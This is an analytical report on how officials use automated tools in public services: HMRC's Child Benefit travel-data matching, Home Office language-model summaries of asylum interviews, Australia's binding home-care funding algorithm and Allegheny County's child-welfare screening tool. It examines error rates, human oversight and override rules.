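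The pressure was partly deliberate. An internal HMRC document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* gave protecting public funds as one reason for suspending payments first. It added that suspension would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility".

In Australia, recipients had to find payslips from jobs they might have left years earlier, sometimes from employers that no longer existed. The department had legal powers to get this information from employers and had used them before. Relying on recipients instead saved staff time and allowed the department to record a debt when a recipient did not reply to its letter.

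Asking the citizen can be fair. A parent knows where she lives better than HMRC does, and claimants already have a duty to report changes. It matters more what the agency does if she doesn't answer and whether she keeps her payments in the meantime.

### The case for data matching

HMRC estimates that it lost £270 million to fraud and error in Child Benefit in 2024–25, or 2% of what it spent on the benefit. Much of this comes from people who do not report a change in their circumstances, and emigration is one of the more common unreported changes. Without matching claims to travel records, HMRC would have to ask millions of families to reconfirm their eligibility or accept the losses.

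In the pilot, HMRC investigated about 4,200 claimants from a sample of 200,000 and found that 2,245 were ineligible. Just over half of the matches were correct, which made a match a very good reason to open an enquiry but a poor reason to stop a payment. HMRC estimates that even the first rollout saved £60 million, and the National Audit Office urged it to keep trying such methods. Meg Hillier, the chair of the Treasury Committee, told HMRC that MPs had no problem with it pursuing fraud and error.

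Suspending payments first seems to have added little to those savings. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, or about £195 a month. If HMRC had waited a month before suspending anyone, it would have paid the 9,300 ineligible claimants roughly £1.8 million more, about 3% of the £60 million. This assumes that each claimant had two children, slightly above the average, and that HMRC recovered none of the extra money.

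HMRC now works in roughly this way. When it restarted the scheme in March 2026, it reinstated the PAYE check, added ferry and rail journeys, and excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Claimants get a month to respond before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it ends the claim. Marks reports that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process by 27 July. It had closed about 650 of them, and almost half of those concerned ineligible people. The final share may be higher, because ineligible cases took longer to close in the first rollout.

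Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million originally forecast for its first five years. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering a longer search period, with safeguards against opening enquiries into absences that predate the claim. With a longer period, HMRC would catch more people who left years ago without telling it, but it would also ask more parents about old trips for which they may no longer have tickets.

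## What the official sees: machine summaries in British asylum cases

Since April 2026, every British asylum caseworker (the Home Office official who decides the claim) has been able to use a language model's summary of what the applicant said. The caseworker also has the full record, unlike the HMRC staff who could suspend a family's Child Benefit without seeing the payroll record that might have cleared the family. But the asylum record is long, and the caseworker may rely on the summary instead. The software gives no score and recommends no outcome, but it can still change the outcome if the summary the caseworker relies on leaves out something important.

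### From the interview to the appeal

An asylum claim has four main stages, according to *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which three barristers wrote for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. The applicant first has a short screening interview, then a substantive interview where they are supposed to explain the whole claim. The transcript of the substantive interview can run to 50 pages or more, and the applicant or their lawyer can get a copy. A caseworker, who may not have conducted the interview, then decides the claim. If the Home Office refuses it, the applicant can usually appeal to a judge in the First-tier Tribunal.

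The caseworker first decides whether the applicant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that could attract persecution, and fears persecution because of it. The caseworker then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the applicant would be persecuted if they returned to their country. That is a lower standard than "probably", so one remark about a threat can decide a case. The Immigration Rules require caseworkers to consider all relevant facts about the applicant and the country.

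The Home Office has two tools that summarise material for asylum caseworkers. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) turns the interview transcript into a short document. Asylum Policy Search (APS), a chat-style tool, finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in particular countries. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation. The group says APS was fully rolled out in July 2025 and ACS in April 2026. But the minister responsible, Norris (2026), described ACS as "not yet fully operational" in *Asylum*, a parliamentary answer of 28 April, so some caseworkers may have got it later.

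### How a summary can change a case

An invented case shows how this could happen. A man tells his interviewer that he never joined an opposition party but delivered its leaflets for two years. Much later in the interview, he mentions that a cousin in the police warned him to leave town.

| Stage | What happens to his account |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The leaflets are on page 9 and the warning is on page 34 |
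| ACS summary | He "was not a member of the party" and went to some protests |
| APS search | The caseworker asks whether the government persecutes ordinary protesters |
| Decision | The caseworker refuses the claim because ordinary protesters are not generally at risk |
| Appeal | The judge has the transcript, along with a refusal letter that mentions neither the leaflets nor the warning |

Everything in the summary is true, but it omits the leaflets, so the fact that he was not a party member makes him sound uninvolved. The omission then leads the caseworker to ask about the wrong group of people in the policy search. APS may return accurate information for that search, so the refusal letter can cite it correctly and look well reasoned.

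Caseworkers can also use APS before an interview, when it may influence what they ask. If it leads them to overlook a risk, they may never ask the applicant about it, and the answer will be missing from the transcript and any later summary.

A careful caseworker could find anything the model had invented by checking each sentence of a summary against the transcript, but could find omissions only by reading the rest of the transcript. Even checking the sentences took a while because, to keep the software simpler, the designers of the pilot version of ACS left out references showing where in the transcript each point came from.

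The barristers cite research in which language models drew mostly on the beginning and end of a long text and overlooked the middle. Other studies found that models handled ambiguity and implied meaning poorly. Frightened people often talk indirectly about violence, so this could be a serious weakness in asylum work. But the studies did not test ACS, so they indicate which errors to look for, not how common those errors are.

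The prompt is the standing instruction that tells the model what to put in a summary, so whoever writes it has decision power over many cases at once. A prompt that emphasised arrests and injuries, for example, might cause the model to leave warnings out of thousands of summaries. The Home Office has refused to publish the ACS prompt, citing cyber security and the risk of abuse.

Others control the remaining steps. The Refugee Convention and Parliament set the criteria, and the applicant and interviewer produce most of the personal evidence. The summary contains no recommendation, and the caseworker can ignore it. OpenAI controls the underlying model, while the Home Office developed the tools with a company called Methods Analytics, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*. The Home Office can withdraw the tools, but a tribunal judge can correct only the case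 under appeal.

### The pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots of both tools in 2024. The department tried ACS in two decision-making units over two eight-week phases. In the first phase 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it, and in the second 45 used it and 15 did not. The caseworkers with ACS logged 334 cases and the comparison group logged 95.

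Caseworkers with ACS reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies that they took about 49 minutes and the comparison group about 72. The APS pilot, in two other units, had 50 caseworkers with the tool and 30 without. APS saved 37 minutes a case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. These figures rely on caseworkers' own reports, and the Home Office chose units based on availability rather than how typical they were.

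Technical specialists checked every ACS summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. This protected the applicants, but it meant the pilot could not show what happens when a caseworker gets a bad summary.

The Home Office found that ACS made no difference to the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions, and a similar proportion passed with and without the tool. This finding is limited because the decisions made with the tool would only have used summaries that a specialist had already approved. The Home Office also does not give the size of the sample.

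Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey after the first ACS phase. Six answered after the second, and the Home Office excluded their responses because there were so few. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office reports that 23% were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people. Confidence in APS was higher, with 79% of 39 respondents thinking it represented the country notes accurately.

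The Home Office also interviewed 11 ACS users, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. They may have been right, but a caseworker who never learned about the policeman's warning could not report that its absence had affected their decision.

### The checks on live use

Home Office specialists checked 203 ACS summaries between April and July 2026. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed an initial assessment. Specialists checked 56 summaries a second time and failed 30 of them. Open Rights Group obtained the results with the help of two MPs.

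*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the counts behind the first figure. It reports that 139 summaries passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 with no reported result. It also quotes the Home Office's definition of failure, from a September reply to a freedom-of-information request. A summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, meaning how well it matches the facts in the interview.

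The specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail on a low relevance score alone. A specialist might still call a summary useless because of a glaring omission, so the failure rate probably includes some summaries with such omissions. The summary in the invented case could easily pass, because it is accurate and gives a caseworker a reasonable idea of what the claim is about.

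For a random sample, the 95% interval around the first-stage rate would be 0.22 ± 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 203), or about 16% to 28%. It is unclear how the Home Office chose the 203 summaries, so the interval may not apply. The true rate would be lower if staff had picked summaries that caseworkers had complained about, and could be higher if they had favoured short, simple interviews.

The second review gives a lower failure rate of 15% (30 of 203), with an interval of about 10% to 20% on the same assumption. The specialists did not fail 26 of the 56 summaries they reconsidered, which suggests that the pass mark depends a good deal on who is judging.

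Open Rights Group describes both rates as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, but the increase does not necessarily mean the tool has got worse. Specialists in the pilot could remove a summary for missing information alone, a rule the live checks do not have. The live checks can fail a summary for not being useful, which the Home Office did not list as a reason for removal in the pilot. The mix of interviews may also have changed. The comparison would be more reliable if the same specialists marked old and new summaries on the same form.

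Whatever the true rate, caseworkers now receive nearly all summaries without the advance check that specialists made in the pilot.

Open Rights Group estimates that 0.3% of summaries were checked, dividing 203 by roughly 70,000 cases, a figure based on an average of 17,515 cases a month. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced, so the real share could be quite different. A random sample of 203 summaries would estimate the error rate almost as precisely for 70,000 cases as for 7,000, but checking a sample does not help the applicants whose summaries are left out of it.

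Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a special inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If close to 15% of summaries were faulty, caseworkers must have received far more than seven faulty ones. They may not notice the faults, or may not think them worth reporting.

Checks on APS are even weaker. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped.

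The promised time savings are also hard to see in the national figures. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group found that monthly initial decisions fell by about 42% after April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025. The average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing or policy changes could explain both, so the figures do not show that ACS caused either change.

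### Whether caseworkers read the transcript

The Home Office tells its critics that people make the decisions. Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* quotes a spokesperson as saying in March that "AI will not decide asylum claims". In a parliamentary answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the government said that caseworkers cannot use ACS to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. The Home Office also says it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

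A bad summary should do little harm if caseworkers read everything. But the 23 minutes saved in the pilot came from the time they spent reviewing transcripts. The barristers doubt that the tool would save any time if caseworkers checked each summary against the full transcript. Illingworth argues that it saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record.

A summary can help a caseworker read a long document faster by telling them what it is about, and a caseworker who conducted the interview may only need a reminder. Relying on the summary is riskier when the case passes to someone who never met the applicant.

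*An inspection of asylum casework (2026)*, by John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, helps show how often this might happen. In a survey of caseworkers, 73% said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim. But staff turnover was very high. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, typically after about 11 months in the job, and someone else would have had to take over any unfinished cases.

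Caseworkers also had reasons to hurry. In the same survey, 84% said senior managers put quantity first, and 2% said quality. Inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 met the Home Office's quality standard, against a target of 75%. The Home Office's own figure was 62%. ACS did not cause these problems, which predate its national rollout, but they make caseworkers less likely to have time to read a 50-page transcript closely after seeing a summary.

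Some staff had already used AI tools that the Home Office had not approved for this work. Inspectors found evidence of improper use of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot in asylum interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these instances, and Tuckett does not say how many there were. In the survey, 38 of 252 caseworkers (15%) said they had used AI tools other than ACS and APS in interviews or decisions. Some of that use may have been harmless, but the Home Office's checks on ACS summaries would not detect any of it.

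The Home Office could test its claim about reading by recording when caseworkers open a transcript and how much of it they view before deciding. This should be feasible, because Norris said the department already logs every question put to APS and can audit them. If a caseworker had a 50-page transcript open for three minutes, they did not read it. A longer time would prove less, because people leave documents open while they do other things.

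Existing quality checks test whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. Illingworth reports that these checks do not cover the summary. A reviewer could therefore find a decision sensible without learning that a faulty summary had shaped it.

Applicants could find omissions that specialists and caseworkers miss. The man in the invented case would notice at once that the policeman's warning was missing. But applicants do not see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them it exists. It has justified this by saying that ACS is an additional aid and that caseworkers must still review the full transcript.

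Showing every applicant the summary would take time and money, particularly for people who need an interpreter or lawyer to read it. The Home Office could start with a random sample of applicants to estimate how often ACS omits something important. It could also show the summary to anyone whose claim a caseworker intends to refuse, since those applicants have the most to lose from an error.

### The legal opinion

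The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson concluded in March 2026 that failing to tell applicants about the tools is "likely to be unlawful" because it is procedurally unfair. According to Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, the Home Office may also breach data protection law if ACS summarises people's personal data inaccurately and they cannot correct the summaries.

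Under older principles of public law, officials must also take relevant facts into account and make reasonable enquiries, and a court can find a decision unlawful if it rests on a material mistake of fact that caused unfairness. An applicant could use these principles to challenge a refusal based on a faulty summary, but would struggle to do so without knowing that there was a summary.

Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on the tools, commissioned the opinion. The opinion relies on the limited information the Home Office had made public, and the barristers expect that the courts will have to settle several of these questions. Their criticism is narrower than the campaign's, since they accept that saving time is almost certainly a legitimate aim if caseworkers still consider all the relevant facts.

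They suggest using an index instead of a summary. For instance, software could list the paragraphs in which an applicant describes torture, and the caseworker would then read the applicant's own words. Caseworkers would still need to read the transcript, because an index can also miss a passage. But an index is less likely to reframe what someone said, and a caseworker can check each entry in seconds.

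### A second summary at the appeal

An appeal gives the applicant another chance to raise a fact that the caseworker missed, but the judge may now also be working from a machine summary. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges have had training in a restricted version of Copilot and have official approval to use it to prepare hearings and write decisions. The tribunals have a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, and judges must decide each case within two weeks of the hearing.

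According to the training materials, judges can use Copilot to summarise the bundle of evidence, draw up a timeline and list the issues in dispute. They can then put that list into a template for the decision. Judges may not use it to analyse the evidence, and they remain responsible for the judgment. The courts service says the tool mainly transcribes decisions that judges dictate and does not help weigh evidence or arguments.

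The line between summarising and analysing is not very clear. Listing the disputed issues requires deciding which disagreements matter. In the invented case, the refusal letter does not mention the policeman's warning, so the Home Office has never disputed it. Copilot might therefore leave it off the list, even though it could be the best evidence that the man is in danger.

Copilot would not automatically repeat the error in the ACS summary, because the judge's bundle should contain the transcript. The parties can also correct a misunderstanding at the hearing. The barristers make a similar point about judges who use summaries to manage large cases. The hearing best protects applicants with a good lawyer, who will have read the transcript and can direct the judge to page 34.

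Judges may also ask Copilot whether a draft decision deals with everything raised in summaries of the evidence and submissions. This check could catch a fact the judge had forgotten, but not one missing from the summaries.

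## Whether the result can be rejected: home-care funding in Australia

Since 1 November 2025, the Australian officials who set older people's home-care funding have had to accept the funding level that an algorithm produces, even if they think it is clinically wrong. An assessor still interviews each applicant, and a delegate (the official with the legal power to decide) still issues the decision. British asylum caseworkers, by contrast, can ignore a machine's summary if they distrust it.

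Support at Home is a national programme that helps pay for services such as cleaning, gardening and meal preparation so that people can stay out of residential care. *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, a Hindustan Times commentary from April 2026, describes eight funding levels, from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8. Someone placed one level too low would lose between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on the level.

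### From the interview to the funding level

Assessors work for organisations under contract to the federal health department. They interview the older person and enter the answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which covers physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. Depending on the answers, the assessor may also use one or more of 11 clinical instruments, which are standard tests of things like mobility, memory and depression.

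Two algorithms then use the answers. One sets the classification, which can be a Support at Home level, a place in a separate programme for more basic help, or a finding that the person is not eligible for ongoing home support. The other sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for funding. The wait can matter as much as the level. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an Australian news story, reports that over 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

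Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe the three layers of the classification algorithm. The first covers what the person can do for herself. The second covers how well she already gets help with the rest. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

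*Aged care single assessment system*, from Australia's national audit office (ANAO), calls the algorithm "rules-based", which means that the same answers always give the same level. The third layer fits that label less neatly because it consists of regression equations. These multiply each factor by a weight and add up the results, and analysts usually estimate the weights from data. People chose the factors, but the weights were probably based partly on past assessments. An expert with the equations could still work through any case by hand.

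The delegate makes the formal decision under section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 and must follow the criteria and methods in the Aged Care Rules 2025. The department reads section 81-10 of those Rules as barring any ongoing home-support classification except the one the algorithm produced. The delegate therefore has no decision power over the level, but the assessor has some, because another assessor might have recorded different answers. Assessors also help write the support plan, within the limits of the result.

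The department has the most influence over the other steps. It designed the form and the algorithms, drawing on experts' scores, and it can change both. Parliament can amend the law that makes the results binding.

### How the override disappeared

The IAT came out of a royal commission on aged care, which recommended in February 2021 that the government replace its two assessment programmes with one. The department started a three-month trial of the new form in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The trial's main purpose was to gather data for refining the classification system, so it couldn't show whether the finished algorithm would give people the right level.

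The department asked Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, whether the data were good enough. The firm mainly considered whether they could support a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. It did not review the modelling or assess whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, as both were outside its remit. It advised that a classification system meant for funding should first run for a period without directly affecting funding, and urged the department not to rely solely on the firm's opinion.

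Taylor Fry found that assessors had used two incontinence scales and a depression scale in under 3% of cases each, or fewer than about 660 people. The firm thought this was probably because few people met the conditions for those tests. Assessors also used the cognitive tests very little in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them of the tests' importance. An independent reviewer should check early how the later algorithm handles people with dementia or depression, although these gaps in the data do not prove that it handles them badly.

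Nobody trialled the algorithm before its launch, according to Aged Care Guide's report of a Senate hearing. The 22,000 "live trials" the department refers to were trials of the questions. The department says it used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to improve the algorithm, and it could argue that that year was the trial period Taylor Fry recommended. But a version changed in response to that year's data needs its own test.

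The government apparently decided to remove the override before most of the 2024–25 assessments took place. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the decision was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Assessors do not seem to have known about it. According to HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, they had been told they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results, then lost that ability without public consultation.

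The department's papers support much of this account. On 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began, the department issued version 8.1 of its assessment manual. Assessors could now override the result only to recommend short-term care (such as end-of-life care), transition care or residential care. They were not to use an override to change someone's ongoing level, for instance from 3 to 4. The department's talking points for calls to assessment organisations that day presented this as a clarification, but also described the permitted circumstances as "now limited". Officials were still exchanging urgent emails about overrides in mid-October.

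The software still had an override button, and an assessor who used it to change a level would be prompted for a reason. The department planned to monitor these overrides and raise them with the assessor's employer as part of managing its contract, although it promised to start with a "supportive and educational approach". An auditor who tried the software without reading the manual could easily conclude that assessors were free to reject its results.

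### The consistency argument

The department defends the binding result by arguing that people with similar needs should get similar funding. Assessors vary in experience and generosity, so if they could change the funding level, it would depend partly on which assessor visited. The department also points out that aged-care funding is limited. A generous override for one person may therefore make someone else wait longer without knowing why.

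The second point is weaker than it sounds, at least for now. HeadTopics reports that the government underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, a figure the MP Rebekha Sharkie raised in Parliament. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed a lack of capacity among care providers. If the main constraint is staff rather than money, a higher level for one person could still make others wait longer for care, but not because of the budget.

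The first point deserves more weight, partly because of how the developers built the algorithm. According to the Hindustan Times commentary, the best method would have been to assess many people, record what care they needed and check whether that care worked well. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts looked at people's answers and estimated how much support they would need. The algorithm therefore approximates expert opinion. Averaged over many cases, that opinion may well be steadier than one assessor's view after one visit, but the assessor has met the person and might notice something the form does not ask about. Experiments can test whether officials improve on an algorithm when they depart from it, and researchers have studied this in American child-welfare screening.

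The department denies that it has shut out clinical judgement. It says that assessors use their judgement when they choose instruments and record answers, and that the algorithm then treats everyone's answers alike. It gave a similar reply about First Nations people, saying that assessors may not override their results either but should consider using culturally appropriate instruments.

This defence is a problem for the consistency argument. If judgement shapes the answers, two assessors can record the same person differently, and the algorithm will give her two different levels. It is easy to guarantee that identical forms get the same level, but to find out whether people with the same needs get the same funding, the department would have to have two assessors independently assess the same group of people and compare the levels. The commentary argues that errors in the 11 instruments compound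 when the tool combines them, but they could also partly cancel out, which is another reason to measure the whole process.

Equal treatment also depends on the questions on the form. Two people can give identical answers but differ in a way the form doesn't cover. An algorithm that gives them the same funding level is consistent, but one of them may not get enough care.

### Changing the answers instead

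An assessor who disagrees with the level cannot replace it, but can go back and change the answers that produced it. In an invented example, a simplified tool gives level 3 for 12 to 14 points and level 4 for 15 to 17. A woman with a progressive disease gets 14. The assessor, an experienced nurse, expects her to lose the use of her hands within months and thinks she needs level 4, but the tool has no question about how fast a disease is advancing. The woman needs some help to shower. Recording that she needs full help would add one point and move her to level 4, but it would make the record of her current needs inaccurate.

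| What the assessor does | Level | What the file shows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides the result, if the rules allow it | 4 | 14 points, a change from 3 to 4, and the reason |
| Accepts the result | 3 | 14 points and no sign of disagreement |
| Changes the answer about showering | 4 | 15 points and no sign of disagreement |
| Accepts the result, and the woman asks for a review | 3, perhaps 4 later | 14 points, her request and its outcome |

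The false answer gets the woman her money, and many people would sympathise with the nurse. But a care provider reading the file would plan too much help in the shower and would not learn about her hands. If a second assessor answers honestly a year later, she may seem to have improved. False answers are also unfair to other applicants, because they only help people whose assessor knows which answers affect the score and is willing to give a false one. They bring back, in a hidden form, the variation between assessors that the binding result was supposed to remove.

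Without overrides, the department also loses information. It says it will monitor the algorithm's outcomes and refine it, and written overrides would be among the most useful things to monitor because they record when a trained assessor thought the result was wrong, and why. Overrides are not always right, as ICE showed when it rewrote its scoring to match supervisors who preferred detention. But without them, the department can't distinguish assessors who agreed with a result from those who altered their answers to get the result they wanted.

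No published figures show how often assessors change answers for this reason. The practice would not be new, since the Dutch screen-level officials did something similar. A change is not necessarily dishonest, because "some help" and "full help" are imprecise terms and a careful assessor may reconsider an answer after seeing an odd result. Plain mistakes in the assessment can be corrected through a formal procedure, in which the delegate asks for a correction within 42 days of the decision. This procedure leaves a record, but it does not cover cases where an accurate form leads to an unsuitable level.

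An auditor could look for altered answers in two ways. If the software records when each answer was entered, the auditor can count how many answers changed after the result first appeared, and how many of those changes raised the level. The auditor can also plot everyone's scores. An unusual cluster just above the threshold for a higher level, with a gap just below it, would suggest that assessors are working backwards from the level they want. Publishing the algorithm makes it easier for assessors to do this, though it also lets outsiders check the calculation.

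Short of restoring the full override, the department could let assessors record when they disagree with the algorithm's level and which level they would have chosen. The algorithm's level would still stand, so funding would stay as uniform as it is now, and the department would find out where its assessors think the algorithm fails. This would help to improve the algorithm, but the woman in the example would still be on level 3.

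### What happened to requests for review

An older person who disagrees with a classification, or their registered supporter, has 28 days from the decision notice to ask the department in writing for a review. Officials told the Senate that there had been 989 requests in the five months after 1 November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, according to David Batt's opposition press release, *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*. That is about 14 times as many a month. Some increase was likely with any new programme, particularly one that attracted so much press coverage. Requests were also a small share of assessments, roughly 1.2% if assessors kept to the 2024–25 rate of about 200,000 a year.

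By July 2026 the department had reported these outcomes, which Aged Care Guide published.

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers therefore changed 132 of the 224 decisions they considered on the merits, or 59%. The error rate among all classifications may be different, because people are more likely to ask for a review if they have a strong case, and someone who got more than she needed has no reason to complain. On the other hand, people who are ill or confused may accept a level that is too low, because 28 days is not long to find out what went wrong. Even an error rate far below 59% could affect thousands of people.

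The 215 withdrawals are hard to interpret because some people may have given up, while others may have got a new assessment or gone into residential care. The 102 requests without standing may include some from relatives who had not registered as supporters. The total of 541 is well below the 989 requests made by the end of March, so if the two counts cover the same kind of request, around 450 or more were still open.

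The department could clarify why reviewers changed the 132 decisions by publishing how many of the changes came from corrected answers. If section 81-10 binds reviewers as it binds delegates, they can only have changed a level by changing the answers, perhaps with new medical evidence. In that case the answers were often open to dispute, at least among people who asked for a review, and the process is less consistent than the department claims. If reviewers may depart from the algorithm, the law leaves more room for judgement than assessors have been told.

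### The Ombudsman's report

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the IAT in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the inquiry, saying that human oversight and review were essential to protect older people. Anderson published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), and he agreed that the current law gives assessors no authority to replace its results.

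In Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, Anderson explains this by saying that the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it created, and "may still not". The October 2025 emails fit that description fairly well. On 19 October, an official wrote that the Rules set out the first two layers of the algorithm but not the equations in the third. It is unclear how the Rules can bind a delegate to a result that depends on equations they leave out. They may do so by requiring the algorithm as a whole, but a delegate or an applicant could not work out the level from the Rules alone.

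The same official wrote that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it, meaning that a person could follow the calculation. Anderson called the IAT a "technological black box" because the public had no adequate explanation of it. A simple algorithm is as opaque as a complicated one if the department withholds the equations. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, nearly a year after the email and less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

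This should be easy to check. An expert would take some real assessments, with names removed, calculate each level from the published material and compare it with the level the person received. If the two differ, either the published rules are incomplete or the software does not follow them.

Anderson also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt royal commission, one on explaining automated decisions and opening them to review, and the other on a body to audit them. He concluded that the department's public statements about trials and consultation gave a misleading impression, because both had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. There had been no meaningful consultation on the current model, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

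The department had also failed to enforce quality-control terms in its contracts with assessment organisations, or to check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. This weakens its argument that clinical judgement enters through the answers. It is also a reason for caution about an override, because an assessor without the right training could make a good result worse.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results are clinically right or establish how often they are wrong. Orange City Life reports that Anderson said many of the outcomes were inappropriate, but he can't have based that on a measured error rate. His findings are strongest on law, transparency and administration. They show that the department could not justify confidence in the results, but they don't establish that most of the results are bad.

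### Override or referral

Anderson made ten recommendations. The central one would change the law to let delegates substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower plan for complex cases.

The government had announced that plan in July. According to CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026), clinical delegates would refer a case to the department if the IAT result did not reflect the person's needs. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Rae said he expected this route to apply to "a very small number of assessments". The government gave more details on 16 October and expects the route to open in January 2027 for exceptional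 circumstances. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced a bill in the Senate to restore the override. A Senate committee then called for immediate changes to the law in an interim report, which Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) covered on 26 November. Ruston's bill had evidently not become law by that date. The committee wants clinicians to be able to override the algorithms at the point of assessment. A Greens senator chairs the committee and the opposition backs its position on overrides, but Labor senators declined to comment on the interim recommendations. The final report is not due until November 2027.

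With an override, the delegate who has the file settles the case and gives a reason, whereas a referral only lets the delegate ask the department to decide whether its own algorithm got the case wrong. Referral protects consistency better, since one team would see all the difficult cases and could apply the same standard. It would also produce the record of disagreements that the present system lacks, if delegates use it. They may not if the form is long, the answer takes weeks, or their employer worries about how the department will view an organisation that refers many cases.

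The number of cases may also be higher than Rae expects. If delegates referred 2% of 200,000 assessments a year, the department would have 4,000 cases to review, on top of requests from older people. It would then have to hire enough clinicians to look at them properly, tighten the definition of "exceptional", or leave applicants waiting for care.

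## Whether officials correct bad advice: child-welfare screening in Allegheny County and related experiments

In Australian home care, the law stops officials from rejecting a result they think is wrong. Child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, may reject any recommendation from their software, although they need a supervisor's agreement to reject the strongest kind. This freedom protects families only if staff can tell when the software is wrong. Researchers had an unusual chance to test whether they can, because a fault showed staff some wrong scores for about a year and a half while they were handling real reports.

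### From the call to the investigation

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) receives about 15,000 calls of concern about children each year, according to its *Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025). Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of child abuse. For reports of a more general risk of harm, such as neglect, the county can choose whether to investigate, according to a DHS review of research on its software (2024). Since August 2016, staff have made these choices with the help of a predictive model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST).

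*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A screener takes the call, looks up the family's records, assesses the danger to the child and writes a recommendation. The screener runs the tool only after these steps, then passes the report to a supervisor, who sees the score and makes the final decision.

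The first version of the tool, which the county used until late 2018, contained two models. One estimated how likely the child was to be reported again within two years if the county dismissed the call. The other estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Both drew on county records of earlier child-welfare contact, criminal justice, mental health and addiction treatment, and public benefits. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20.

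Staff saw only one number, the highest score from either model for any child in the report. Suppose a caller reports that a brother and sister are often alone at night. The boy scores 9 on the new-report model and 12 on the foster-care model, and the girl scores 16 and 11. The screen shows 16 for the whole report and labels it high risk because the score is 15 or more.

If the girl's foster-care score had been 18 or more, the screen would have labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. Despite the name, a supervisor could still dismiss the report after documenting a reason.

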